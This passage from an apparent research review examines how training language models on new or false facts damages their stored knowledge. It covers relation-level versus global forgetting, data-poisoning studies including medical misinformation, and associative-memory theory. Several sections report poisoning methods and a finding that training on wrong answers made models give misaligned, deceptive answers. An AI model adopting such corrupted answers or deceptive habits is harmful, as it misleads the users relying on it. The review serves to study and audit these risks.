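All four kinds of question depend on the same relation, since the model needs the birth year to say whether it is odd, however the question is phrased. If the damage were to the relation itself, rewording the question should not reduce it by almost two thirds. Much of the apparent relation-level damage in this experiment may therefore be damage to how the model handles a particular wording. Auditors cannot distinguish the two with one question template per relation, so they need several differently worded questions for each.

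Dang and colleagues also found a possible mechanism. When they trained the model on new facts, its attention layers gave less weight to the person's name, and accuracy fell along with that weight. Penalizing changes to the attention layers' outputs reduced the forgetting. If the answer depends less on the name and more on the rest of the question, the model will make mistakes about anyone when the question has the same wording. This could produce errors across a whole relation without erasing the facts about each person.

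The recovery in accuracy supports this. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on new facts for all four relations, but used known facts for the last 20% of the training data. Its accuracy on held-out people was close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Even when the known facts left out one relation, the model did much better on that relation than it would have otherwise. None of the known facts were about the people in the test, so the model could not have relearned the answers from them.

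Most of these results come from fine-tuning on questions, whereas *RESTOR* used continued pretraining on passages. Dang and colleagues also tried continued pretraining, but their text consisted of questions and answers. In the basic run, the model lost an average of 5 points on the relation with new facts. With ten times as much data, it lost 63 points, and they attribute the difference to the larger number of weight updates. Damage can also spread to other relations. The average loss on those was under 4 points in the larger run, but the model lost 21 points on degree subjects after training on new facts about universities, and 18 points on universities after training on new facts about degree subjects.

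The two studies are consistent if forgetting depends on how closely the whole question, including the name, resembles the training questions. Kaplan and colleagues kept the wording the same and found little forgetting when the names were very different. Dang and colleagues used similar names and found much less forgetting when the relation and wording changed. But neither study varied both the names and the relation in the same model. That would require training on one relation with place-like names and with identifiers, then testing real places on that relation and another. The training data would also have to exclude known facts, which could protect either relation from forgetting.

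### Training protects the facts it includes

A smaller study of biological terms supports the point about protection. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary that gives each term an identifier, such as GO:0005739 for "mitochondrion". They held back another 400 terms. The relation was the same for every term.

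Before training, the model gave the correct identifiers for 22 terms in the training set and 21 held-back terms. Over 20 epochs, it got 24 of these 43 wrong at least once. In a statistical model of the time to first error, the rate of first errors for the trained terms was about a tenth of that for the held-back terms (hazard ratio 0.10, 95% interval 0.03 to 0.32).

Training on the relation rarely helped the model with held-back terms. Of the 379 it had got wrong at the start, it got only 22 (5.8%) right at any point. For most of these 22, it had already produced the right identifier at least once in 50 random samples before training. The low rate makes sense because one term's identifier gives almost no information about another's.

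The estimates are rough because only 43 terms were initially correct. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also did not include a second relation or a run with only known facts, and they did not test whether the terms most similar to the trained ones degraded faster. Their results therefore fit relation-level damage, interference between similar terms and global damage equally well.

### Would false facts behave differently?

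Someone who favours the relation-level explanation can reply that new facts do not contradict old ones. A model can learn that Bergadena is in Greece without giving up any answer it had before, but teaching it that Mandela was a musician requires making that answer more probable than the one it already gives. Gekhman and colleagues considered using fake facts in their study but decided against it because they worried that these might behave differently from real ones.

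Training on new facts differs less from training on false ones than it seems to, because a model usually gives some answer even when it hasn't learned the fact. When asked where a place called Benedict is, PaLM 2-S answered Louisiana or New Mexico. The right answer was Hubbard County, and training on it had to displace those guesses. The main difference is that false facts often displace answers to which the model assigns high probability.

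If similarity between names drives the damage, false facts about real people should damage the model's knowledge of similar people at least as much as new facts do, since the model already represents the targeted people as people. But many passages that contradict what the model has learned about occupations might also teach it that its usual answers about occupations are wrong, which new facts cannot do. This could affect its answers about everyone who has an occupation, whatever their name, and none of the experiments with new facts would have detected it.

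*RESTOR* does suggest a difference, because the model forgot a lot while apparently learning little of the false facts. In the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, the model forgot old facts as it learned new ones, and forgot little when it learned little. Either false facts do harm before the model adopts them as answers, or something else in the *RESTOR* passages caused much of the loss.

A version of the place-name test with false facts would help to decide between these explanations. Researchers could train the model to place some real cities in the wrong countries, then test it on other cities, grouped by how similar their representations are to those of the targeted cities. If the errors were concentrated among the most similar cities, interference between entities would be the better explanation. If errors increased equally across all the other cities but not on unrelated facts, that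 would support the relation-level explanation, which currently lacks such evidence.

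## Training on false facts: does the damage stop at the relation?

A model trained on false answers might learn to give wrong answers to questions in general, without forgetting anything about occupations or birthplaces. This could explain the results of *RESTOR* even if no relation was corrupted, because the model would also give wrong answers about the 25 untargeted people. In the two-by-two audit, this tendency would look like global damage, but unlike ordinary forgetting, it would leave the correct answers in the model.

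Experiments with new facts tell us little about this. We need experiments that train a model on answers it would otherwise reject.

### Learning to answer wrongly

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained the open model Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They had a model write a wrong answer to each question and then asked it three times to make the answer worse. GPT-4.1-mini rated how wrong each answer was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. For a question about where to go to see the Eiffel Tower, the answer at the mildest level is Madrid, the answer at the middle level is London, and the answer at the worst level says the tower is floating in the Gulf of Mexico. They trained a separate model on each level in each domain, and trained control models on correct answers.

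The trained models also gave wrong answers to new questions from the same domain, and these were about as wrong as the answers in training. But when the researchers offered six options, consisting of the true answer and one from each level, the models' probabilities still favoured the true answer. The models therefore had not lost the ability to identify the right answer, even though they no longer wrote it. (Their internal state had changed too. A classifier that reads truthfulness from a model's activations found it harder to separate the trained kind of wrong answer from the truth.)

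The training also led the models to give misaligned answers, meaning harmful or deceptive ones, to open-ended questions unrelated to the training. After training on wrong arithmetic, the share of misaligned answers was 4% at the mildest level of wrongness and over 60% at the worst. In all four domains, the share rose as the original model's belief in the training answers fell.

This is good evidence that wrong answers can teach a model something much broader than a corrupted relation, but it is harder to place in the audit. The new trivia questions are presumably mostly about untargeted entities, but the researchers did not sort them by relation, so the results combine corrupted relations with others that may never have come up in training. Arithmetic problems have no entities or relations in the relevant sense. The researchers also did not test whether a model trained on wrong trivia answers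 gets the rules of football wrong.

The models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, mostly held up, with a modest drop at some levels of trivia training. This is weak evidence against global damage, because on multiple-choice questions these models still chose the correct answers even in the domain where they had learned to answer wrongly. A model could have acquired a general habit of writing false answers and kept its MMLU score.

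### One false fact, written in two ways

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also tried changing one fact at a time, since few people would train a model on thousands of absurd answers. They chose 12 facts that the original model strongly favoured, such as the result of the Brexit referendum, and created two sets of false answers for each, with matched controls that gave the true outcome.

For the "instructed-false" set, the researchers prompted the model writing the answers to be incorrect about Britain and the EU, to claim that Remain had won, and never to admit that this was false. For the "immersive-false" set, the prompt described a world in which Remain had won and the consequences of that result. The researchers deleted these prompts before training, so the training data contained no instruction to lie, and any difference between the two versions had to come from the answers.

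Both versions taught the model to state the false outcome, but the instructed-false answers produced more misaligned responses than the immersive-false ones for all 12 facts on one set of test questions, and for 11 of the 12 on another. Training on the true answers did not change the rate. The further the truthfulness classifier still rated the true statement above the false one, the more misaligned the model tended to be. The correlation was 0.96 for the instructed-false models and 0.80 for the immersive-false ones, excluding a fact about Pluto that did not fit the pattern.

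Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from stating something the model still represents as false. That is plausible, but the experiment covered only 12 facts, and it varied the framing rather than the belief itself, so something else in the wording could have affected both the belief and the harm. A simple word-count classifier could tell the two kinds of answer apart 89.3% of the time, although its accuracy fell to 59.6% on a fact left out of its training data.

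In the audit, the single-fact experiment covers the trained fact and, through MMLU, untargeted entities with uncorrupted relations. The researchers report MMLU scores for two of the facts, and both stayed within about a point of the original model's. They scored MMLU by the probability of the answer letters, so the same caution applies here. They did not test the corrupted relation on other entities or other relations of the targeted entity, so we don't know whether a model that says Britain stayed in the EU also gives wrong answers about Norway's membership or Britain's currency.

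### Does a habit of falsehood explain *RESTOR*?

The passages in *RESTOR* differ from these training sets in ways that should weaken such a habit. They describe people in ordinary prose, which is closer to the immersive-false answers than to the instructed-false ones. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained only on questions and answers, not documents.

A more serious problem is that the damage in *RESTOR* grew as Rezaei and colleagues mixed in more true facts. If the model were learning that text is usually false, the damage should have been greatest when all the text was false. But the added true facts mostly concerned countries and landmarks, so the model could have learned to be wrong only about people. No number of true sentences about China would correct that narrower habit. The habit would also make the model wrong about people's birthplaces and languages even if no passage had falsified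 them, so testing those facts could distinguish it from corrupted relations.

### Varying the share of false statements

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) varied the share of falsehoods without adding unrelated facts. They took 52 questions with well-established answers and gave each a plausible false alternative, such as Marseille for the capital of France or 78 for the atomic number of gold. They wrote each version in several styles, including news, forum posts and encyclopedia entries. They then continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on these texts alone.

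When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half were false and to above 55% when at least 90% were false, reaching about 64% in the largest model. (The abstract gives "over 55%" whenever half or more are false, which does not match the detailed results.) The share of answers that were neither the true nor the false one stayed at roughly 25–35% throughout, so the false answers mainly replaced correct ones.

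The models' preferences stayed stable for long stretches of training and then shifted abruptly. When all statements were false, the shift came after about 1,000 of the 12,000 steps. If many facts flipped at the same time, a shared change inside the model might be responsible. But the models were trained on all the facts over the same period, so separate changes could also have coincided.

Churina and colleagues then checked which answer the model favoured at each layer. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the shift towards false answers occurred mostly in layers 25 to 36, the last third of the network. When asked about the fastest animal, the model preferred "cheetah" to the false "tiger" until layer 26, but on a question about zebras and okapis it favoured the false answer as early as layer 9. Replacing the corrupted model's internal state at a late layer with the clean model's restored the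 correct preference in up to 56.8% of cases. This is weaker evidence about where the damage lies than it seems, because a replacement near the output leaves the corrupted model little to compute. Still, it fits the finding in *Knowingly Wrong* that a model can write a false answer while some of its internal state favours the true one.

Some damage went beyond the trained facts. Performance fell sharply on HellaSwag, a commonsense test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Training of the same length without false statements caused only a modest decline, so this loss seems to depend on the false content. Late in training, the models also stopped giving coherent reasons for their false answers and instead produced repetitive loops or fragments.

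The training seems to have changed several abilities in different directions, rather than creating a general tendency to state falsehoods. Such a tendency should have lowered scores on TruthfulQA, whose questions people often answer with popular misconceptions, but performance there was largely stable. In the 7-billion-parameter models, scores on a logic test even rose. The size of these effects is uncertain, because Churina and colleagues emphasise Cohen's d, the difference divided by the variation between measurements. When measurements vary little, d can be very large even if accuracy has hardly changed.

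The benchmarks give a rough measure for facts that involve neither a targeted entity nor a corrupted relation, and the 52 questions test the trained facts. The main results don't test the same relation on untrained entities, which is the test that matters most for the claim in *RESTOR*. It would have been easy to add questions about the capital of Germany or the atomic number of silver. Some could have come from the 160 items, out of 212 in the full dataset, that the researchers did not use for training. The main results also don't test other facts about the trained entities, such as the currency of France.

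### False capitals for 11 countries

*Misinformation Without Triggers* comes closer to testing this. Its training text covers the capitals of 43 countries and repeats false statements about 11 of them, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. The matched control repeats the true capitals instead. After 1,000 false statements per country, eight models preferred the false capital in 95.8–100% of direct comparisons.

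The researchers then set up a game in which a model answers seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital is among four named cities, and a fixed rule uses the answers to pick one of eight cities. Compared with truthful training, training on false statements raised the rate of picking the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points, while overall accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points. Gemma-2-9B lost the most accuracy, 26.4 points, but picked the false capital only 10.3 points more often, so many of its new errors were other cities.

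A model that answers some questions as if the capital were Paris and others as if it were Berlin can lead the fixed rule to a third city. This result therefore need not mean that the damage spread to cities the false statements never linked to the country. The smallest model's results support this explanation. Its accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.7% on questions that put the true and false capitals in different groups, but rose from 73.1% to 76.2% on questions that put them in the same group. If the model had learned to answer falsely in general, it should have become worse at both.

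The study's results on MMLU, a general exam, are also evidence against a global effect of falsehood. The model lost 4.39 points after training on false capitals and 4.08 after truthful training, and the 0.31-point difference could be chance.

The study therefore gives a result for trained facts and, with a proper control, a multiple-choice figure for unrelated knowledge. It doesn't show whether the models got worse at the capitals of the other 32 countries, because the game covers only the 11 targeted ones. Testing the other 32 would probably still underestimate leakage, because the training text contains 465 true statements for each country, and including known facts in training helps protect a model's knowledge of a relation. A fair test would leave some countries out of the text. The study also doesn't test other facts about the targeted countries.

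### When correcting the fact does not repair the model

The same researchers found broader damage after they tried to correct the false capitals. In one experiment, they trained models on false statements in place of the true ones, then trained them on the true statements. The models again preferred the true capital in 96.4–100% of comparisons, but their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly worse than guessing among eight cities. Models trained truthfully from the start and then given the same correction scored 88.4%.

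The corrected models picked the false capitals on only 25 of 825 boards, so they had not simply gone back to them. On questions where both capitals were in the same group, and either one therefore gave the same answer, they scored 39.1%, against 86.1% for the truthful models. Poisoning followed by correction had evidently damaged the models' ability to answer this kind of question, even though they could state the fact. This result comes from three runs of one small model. Game accuracy after correction was much higher, at 82.7%, when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them.

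Another experiment used real Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, 183 people had faced some form of legal action, and only 24 of them were charged over deliberately lit fires. Models trained on the posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Only 7 of the 15 included the number 183, so a check for that number alone would have missed the other 8. Graders in an audit therefore need to look for related false claims as well as exact copies of the injected answer.

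### One surprising answer spreads to other subjects

The most direct evidence of spread within a relation comes from *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords from four themes (colours, places, jobs and foods). The texts ranged from true statements to scrambled words, so only some were false. The researchers inserted one text at a time into 20 to 40 consecutive training batches of eight examples, then tested the model on other subjects.

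After learning a text in which people associate joy with the colour vermilion, the model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this priming and measure it as

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword}\mid T)}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword}\mid T)}\right],$$

where T is an unrelated opening such as "The color of the sand typically is". A score of 10 means that the keyword became ten times as likely on average. Priming was strong for openings with the same theme as the text and much weaker, though still present, for openings with other themes.

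If we treat "colour of" as a relation, the relation-level explanation predicts this pattern. The study has measurements for the trained text, other entities with the same relation, and other entities with different relations. It lacks only measurements for other facts about the trained entity, such as whether the model still describes joy correctly in other ways.

But these scores measure the answer distribution, not accuracy. A keyword whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores 100 but will still almost never appear. Since the score tracks only the keyword, it would also miss a general loss of knowledge. The model could forget half the world's capitals without becoming any more likely to answer "vermilion". Some samples also included the correct answer, such as one that described polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

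Sun and colleagues could predict the amount of priming from the probability that the model gave the keyword in its text before training. Priming usually occurred when that probability was below about one in a thousand, and there was very little above it. The pattern held in PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models. The model often gives a false object a low probability, so an apparent effect of falsehood could be an effect of improbability, and an equally improbable true fact might spread just as far. The truthful control in an audit should ideally use true facts that were as improbable to the model as the false ones. A control that only repeats facts the model has already learned makes the false texts look worse by comparison.

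### Damage to subjects outside the training

A medical study reports a broader effect. Alber and colleagues put false medical information into a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary of their *Nature Medicine* article. Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a press account, quotes the researchers as saying that the models also produced more harmful content than the baseline about concepts the attack had not targeted.

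This shows an effect on untargeted entities, but the reported result isn't broken down by relation. False claims about one drug's side effects might have affected answers about other drugs' side effects, or the models might have become less reliable about medicine generally. "Harmful content" is also a different measure from factual accuracy. The models are less likely to have learned to produce falsehoods on every subject, because so little of the training data was false. NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, reports increased harm when as little as 0.001% of the data was corrupted, and a model that always favoured false statements would have predicted nearly all of that data badly.

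Training on false facts can also affect unrelated subjects in ways that a fact audit would miss. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained 25 versions of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 invented documents supporting a single false fact. They then asked the models whether 24 real entities and 24 fictional ones, such as Hogwarts or the invented Ondari River, were real or fictional, and compared the probability of "real" for the two groups. The training made the models worse at telling the groups apart, although their scores on three general benchmarks hardly changed.

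When these models processed a false fact they had not been trained on, words such as "false" and "wrong" still appeared in their internal activations. The damage therefore does not look universal, but it did reach entities and a question that had little to do with the trained fact. Training on the same number of invented documents about a true fact would help to show whether falsehood caused the damage or the style of the documents was enough.

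### Testing relations that the training never corrupted

To tell a general tendency to answer falsely from damage limited to the falsified relations, researchers need the audit's figures for relations the training did not falsify. If the training falsified only occupations and citizenships, for example, they could check birthplaces and languages. The model should answer each question freely and also choose between the true answer and plausible alternatives. The table gives the expected results for people the false training data did not target, compared with a truthful control.

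| Explanation | Corrupted relation, free answer | Uncorrupted relation, free answer | Uncorrupted relation, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted relation | Falls | Holds | Holds |
| Habit of answering falsely | Falls | Falls | Holds |
| General loss of recall | Falls | Falls | Falls |

The prediction that a habit of answering falsely would leave multiple-choice accuracy intact relies on *Knowingly Wrong*, and other training methods might produce a habit that affects both formats. The free answers are therefore the more important test. If they become less accurate on occupations but stay accurate on birthplaces and languages, a general habit of answering falsely cannot explain the drop.

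If accuracy on birthplaces also falls, questions about other kinds of entity would show whether the model has learned to be wrong only about people. The researchers should test sentence completions as well as questions, because errors learned from question-and-answer pairs may not appear in ordinary prose.

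## Theory: why training on some facts moves others

In *RESTOR*, the model lost many correct answers while apparently learning few of the false ones, and it lost almost as many about people the false passages never mentioned. In an associative memory, facts with similar keys share weights, so changing one can affect the rest, which would not be expected if the model stored each fact separately. Palit and colleagues' equations for an associative memory imply that when training on new facts begins, facts outside the training set can move almost as much as those inside it.

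### How one update moves every fact

In their model, the key of fact i has two parts:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i.$$

The unit vector μ is the same for every fact, and e_i is a random unit vector specific to fact i. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. In a language model, the shared part could come from many questions being worded similarly.

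The overlap between two keys is their dot product. The shared parts contribute α. The remaining terms involve random directions, which are nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions, so they contribute almost nothing. Two different facts therefore overlap by about α, while a fact overlaps with itself by about 1.

A weight matrix W turns each key into a hidden state, h_i = Wk_i, and a second matrix reads the answer from that state. Suppose we train on n facts. Let δ_b be the error of trained fact b, meaning the direction in which a small change to its hidden state would raise its loss fastest. Gradient descent then changes W in proportion to −(1/n)Σδ_b k_bᵀ. Multiplying this by the key of any fact a gives the movement of that fact's hidden state:

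$$\Delta h_a = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_b (k_b\cdot k_a)\,\delta_b.$$

Training on a fact moves every fact, including itself, in proportion to the trained fact's error times the overlap between their keys. For an untrained fact, these overlaps are all about α, so it moves by about −α times the average error of the trained facts. A trained fact's overlap with itself is 1 instead of α, which adds −(1 − α)/n times its own error.

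If α = 0.3 and 500 trained facts have identical errors of length 1 (invented values), the first update moves an untrained fact by 0.3 units and a trained fact by 0.3 + 0.7/500 = 0.3014 units, less than half a percent further. If both answers were equally secure beforehand, the first updates would damage them almost equally. The gap is larger with fewer trained facts. With only ten, a trained fact would move by 0.37 units.

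This would explain why *RESTOR* found similar losses of knowledge about targeted and untargeted people. But Palit and colleagues trained their models on facts that were new to them and contradicted nothing they had learned, rather than on falsehoods.

### Adding relations and entities to the model

All pairs of keys in this model overlap equally, so the model cannot distinguish relation-level from global damage. An extension not in the paper gives each key two more parts, one of strength β shared with facts about the same relation and one of strength γ shared with facts about the same person. Two facts about occupation then overlap by α + β, and two facts about Mandela by α + γ.

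Suppose the training data gives false values for five relations of 100 people, 500 facts in all, and that α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and γ = 0.2. A question about one of the five relations shares its relation with a fifth of the trained facts, so its relation part adds 0.2/5 = 0.04 to the movement. A question about one of the 100 people shares its entity with only a hundredth of them, so its entity part adds 0.2/100 = 0.002. With identical errors again, the four groups of the audit move as follows:

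| Question | Movement |
|---|---|
| Targeted person, trained relation | 0.3426 |
| Untargeted person, trained relation | 0.3400 |
| Targeted person, untrained relation | 0.3020 |
| Untargeted person, untrained relation | 0.3000 |

In this example, the relation matters 20 times as much as the person, even though both parts of the key are equally strong, because each relation occurs in 20 times as many trained facts as each person does. This is a reason to expect more relation-level than entity-level damage whenever false data covers many people and few relations. Most of the movement in this example is global, however. It would be mostly relation-level if α were small and β were large, but nobody has measured α or β for the questions in *RESTOR*.

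### When the movement does damage

Training on some facts can shift a model's predictions about another fact without changing its correct answer. If the trained facts shift those predictions in different directions, their effects largely cancel. If they raise the probability of answers that were very unlikely to begin with, the correct answer remains the most likely.

Palit and colleagues designed an experiment in which the errors would produce similar corrections. They divided a vocabulary of 32 answers into two halves and trained the memory on 128 facts with answers from the first half (set A) and 128 with answers from the second (set B). Then they trained it on 128 new facts, all with answers from the second half. The memory initially spread its predictions for the new keys over both halves, so nearly every correction moved probability to the second half. Because all the keys share the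 direction μ, the corrections also moved probability to the second half for the old facts, which was wrong for set A.

More generally, the average push towards an answer depends on

$$q(y)-\bar p(y),$$

where q(y) is the share of the trained facts that have answer y and p̄(y) is the probability that the model gives y, averaged over those facts. A large gap means that some answers are more common in the new data than the model expects. When the researchers drew the new answers from the whole vocabulary, the old hidden states still moved together nearly as far, but their push towards the second half was only a tenth as strong, and the old facts faded gradually without a sudden loss.

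Because of this condition, an audit could find that accuracy fell only on the corrupted relation even though training had changed scores for every question. Suppose the false passages call many people musicians and so raise the score of "musician" for every question. That could change the model's answer about a person's occupation, where "musician" was already plausible, but is unlikely to change its answer about their birthplace.

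### Collapse, recovery and erosion

During this training, accuracy on set A fell to a low of 17%. But for 93% of the set's facts, the model still ranked the correct answer first among the answers in that fact's half. Most of the errors occurred because the model ranked answers favoured by the shift above the correct one. When Palit and colleagues removed the part of the weight change that acted on the shared direction, accuracy at this lowest point rose to 100%.

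As training on the new facts continued, recall of set A partly returned. The cause was normalisation, a step in every transformer that rescales a hidden state to a fixed length. Suppose a state has a fact-specific part of length 1 and training adds a perpendicular shared shift of length 2. The total length is then √5, so rescaling the state to length 1 shrinks the fact-specific part to 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. A large shift therefore greatly shrinks the part of the state that distinguishes one fact from another.

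At first this helps the new facts, because their fact-specific parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned them, the same parts point to the right answers and the shift gets in the way. Up to a positive factor, the length s of the shift changes at the rate

$$\dot s \;\propto\; \alpha\,\sigma\left(\sigma\,\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\,\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}}\right).$$

Here σ is the length of the fact-specific parts. γ_sh measures how much the shared direction favours the correct answers to the new facts over the model's current predictions, and γ_ind measures the same for the fact-specific parts. γ_sh soon falls close to zero, because the shared direction can select the right half of the vocabulary but not the right answer within it. γ_ind starts negative, which makes the shift grow. It turns positive as the model learns the individual facts, which makes the shift shrink.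 Without normalisation, the second term disappears, and in that version of the experiment the model never recovered the old facts.

The third stage, erosion, comes from the small overlaps specific to each pair of facts. These overlaps push every old fact in a slightly different direction, and nothing in the equations reverses those pushes. When the model got a fact from set A wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the closest key twice as often as that of a random new fact. Removing the shared direction from every training step prevented the collapse, but after 5,000 steps accuracy on the old facts was 45%, slightly worse than the 51% without the intervention.

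An experimenter who tests a model only once could therefore see very different kinds of damage depending on when training stopped. Early on, the old facts are mostly hidden, and later some of them are lost. *RESTOR* might have tested its model during a collapse, which would fit how heavily the model's knowledge suffered and how little it learned of the false facts. That is a guess, because we can't tell where the model was in this sequence from five epochs and some 300 exposures per fact.

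### The same pattern in transformers

The memory has only two weight matrices, and its data was built to meet the necessary conditions, so the results might not carry over to a language model. Palit and colleagues therefore returned to their transformer trained on invented biographies. It had learned six attributes for each of 2,000 people in group A and 2,000 in group B. The researchers then trained it on 500 new people whose answers came from the same half as group B's.

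Recall of group A fell to 12%, while 86% of the facts still ranked first among the answers in their own half. For each attribute, the researchers then averaged the change in answer scores over all the old facts and subtracted that average. This removed the collapse and left only a slow decline. In a version of the transformer with feed-forward layers, recall fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and later declined to 75%. The same subtraction raised the lowest point to 99%.

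These experiments fill only the audit's column for untargeted people on trained relations. The new biographies covered all six attributes, so there was no untrained relation to compare. The researchers measured the common shift separately for each attribute but do not report whether the shifts for different attributes pointed the same way.

### A pretrained model, and whether the damage crossed relations

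Palit and colleagues got better evidence from OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights. Before further training, it recalled 87% of a test set of 422 facts about relations such as manufacturer, headquarters and citizenship. They then trained it, in separate runs, on two kinds of new facts. One kind gave invented people a random employer, birth city, citizenship and language. The other matched real products to their manufacturers, which the model could not recall beforehand. No new answer began with the same token as any answer in the test set.

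To remove the common shift, the researchers subtracted the top singular component from the change that training had made to each of the 112 weight matrices in the model's transformer blocks. This component is the single pattern, pairing one input direction with one output direction, that accounts for the largest part of the change. As a control, they subtracted a random pattern of the same size.

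| New facts | Training step | New facts recalled | Old facts recalled | Old facts, top component removed | Old facts, random component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 3% | 28% | 77% | 28% |
| Invented people | 400 | 90% | 38% | 70% | 38% |
| Real products | 80 | 46% | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Real products | 400 | 100% | 55% | 79% | 55% |

In the first row, the model has lost about two thirds of the old answers it could give but has learned only 3% of the new facts. So a pretrained model, too, can lose old knowledge well before it learns the new facts. In the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, by contrast, forgetting accompanied learning.

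Removing the component also lowered recall of the new facts, from 90% to 40% in the second row, so it may just have undone part of the training. Palit and colleagues checked this by comparing models with equal recall of the new facts. With training on real products, when both models recalled 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited model 73%. Undoing part of the training would not have produced this difference.

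The run on real products is also evidence about relations, because it trained the model on only one, manufacturer. Recall of the mixed test set fell by 32 points, or about 135 of the 422 facts. If the damage had stayed within the trained relation, manufacturer facts would have to make up at least 32% of the test set. Damage to other relations seems more likely, and the model's loss on a sample of ordinary text also rose. But the researchers do not break down the results by relation, so we can't tell how much of the damage was specific to manufacturer facts and how much was global.

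The run on invented people collapsed and then partly recovered, but the run on real products kept declining. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's type provides some information about its manufacturer, as a car model does about a carmaker. The shared direction would then keep helping the model predict the new answers, so training would never remove it. They caution that the two kinds of facts also differ in other ways, and that they tested only one pretrained model.

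If they are right, false data would be particularly harmful when nearly every passage gives the same false answer, such as "musician" for a person's occupation. The model could then predict that answer from the question alone and would not need to learn the individual facts, so the shift towards "musician" could persist. This extrapolates from their account, since they did not test facts that contradict what the model already knows.

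### Overlap between particular facts

Kaplan and colleagues use the same kind of memory but emphasise the differences between overlaps. In their version, learning a new fact j with answer a changes the score of any answer y for an old subject h by

$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\rho_{jh}, \qquad \rho_{jh}=k_j\cdot k_h.$$

Here η is the learning rate, u_y is the output direction for answer y, and ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The first factor depends only on the answers, and the second depends only on how similar the two subjects are. When the model learns that the invented place Bergadena is in Greece, its score for Greece as the location of Milan therefore rises in proportion to the overlap between Bergadena and Milan.

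Over M new facts, part of this effect accumulates as a bias and part fluctuates at random. The bias stays bounded as M grows, so the fluctuation dominates, and its size depends on the summed squared overlap:

$$\Pr[\text{forget } h]\approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right),\qquad S_h=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\rho_{jh}^2.$$

The margin m_h is how far the correct answer leads its closest rival, d is the number of dimensions, and g is a decreasing function. Forgetting should rise with the number of new facts and their similarity to the old fact, and fall with the model's confidence in the old fact. The measurements roughly fit this prediction, since place-like names did more harm than random identifiers, and losses were larger for facts the model knew less firmly.

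The formula does not match the results, however, if we use the similarities that the researchers measured as the overlaps. Random identifiers had an average cosine similarity of 0.45 with real cities. The average squared overlap is then at least 0.45² ≈ 0.20, so S_h is at least 200,000 for a million identifiers. For 10,000 place-like names, S_h cannot exceed 10,000, because a squared cosine is never more than 1. By the formula, the million identifiers should therefore cause more forgetting, but they caused a loss of at most 4 points, compared with 10 for the 10,000 names. Kaplan and colleagues say that the model predicts only which condition does more harm, but with these overlaps that prediction is wrong here.

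The common-shift analysis suggests a possible explanation, though neither paper makes this argument. Most of the overlap between identifiers and cities may come from a part that all names share. The pushes through a shared part cancel out if the new answers match the frequencies the model expects, and Kaplan and colleagues had spread the countries about evenly over the new places. Only the remaining overlap would then do lasting harm, and identifiers have little of it. Their derivation leaves out this cancellation because it assumes that every new fact has a different answer, which they acknowledge is not true of their data.

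On this reading, the two theories describe different parts of the same update. The average overlap shifts all entities together, while differences between overlaps produce errors concentrated among similar entities. The internal measurements are harder to reconcile. Palit and colleagues found that the old facts moved together during the collapse and kept their relative positions. Kaplan and colleagues found that, after training on place-like names, the representations of real places had also moved relative to one another. Timing could explain the difference, because Kaplan and colleagues followed training for 100 epochs, by which time the fact-specific changes should dominate.

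In *RESTOR*, a common shift should reduce accuracy about equally for all the untargeted people, after controlling for the model's initial accuracy on questions about each person, whereas interference should reduce it most for those who most resemble the targeted people.

### Models learn the answers to a relation before the individual facts

Neither theory treats the entity and the relation as separate inputs, so neither explains why a relation should have a special role. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) studies a model that receives them separately. In each training example, one subject and one relation appear among irrelevant tokens, and the model has to predict the answer.

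They proved that a simplified one-layer transformer goes through a stage in which it ignores the subject. Asked for the capital of France, it gives the capital of a random country. At that stage its predictions approximately match

$$p^*(a\mid r)=\sum_s p(s\mid r)\,\mathbf 1[a=a^*(s,r)],$$

which is the answer distribution of relation r. The sum adds up the probability of every subject s whose correct answer a*(s, r) is a. The proof assumes at least 8R√(2D) subjects, where R is the number of relations and D is the largest number of answers for any relation. It also assumes that no two relations share an answer, which is false of birthplace and place of death.

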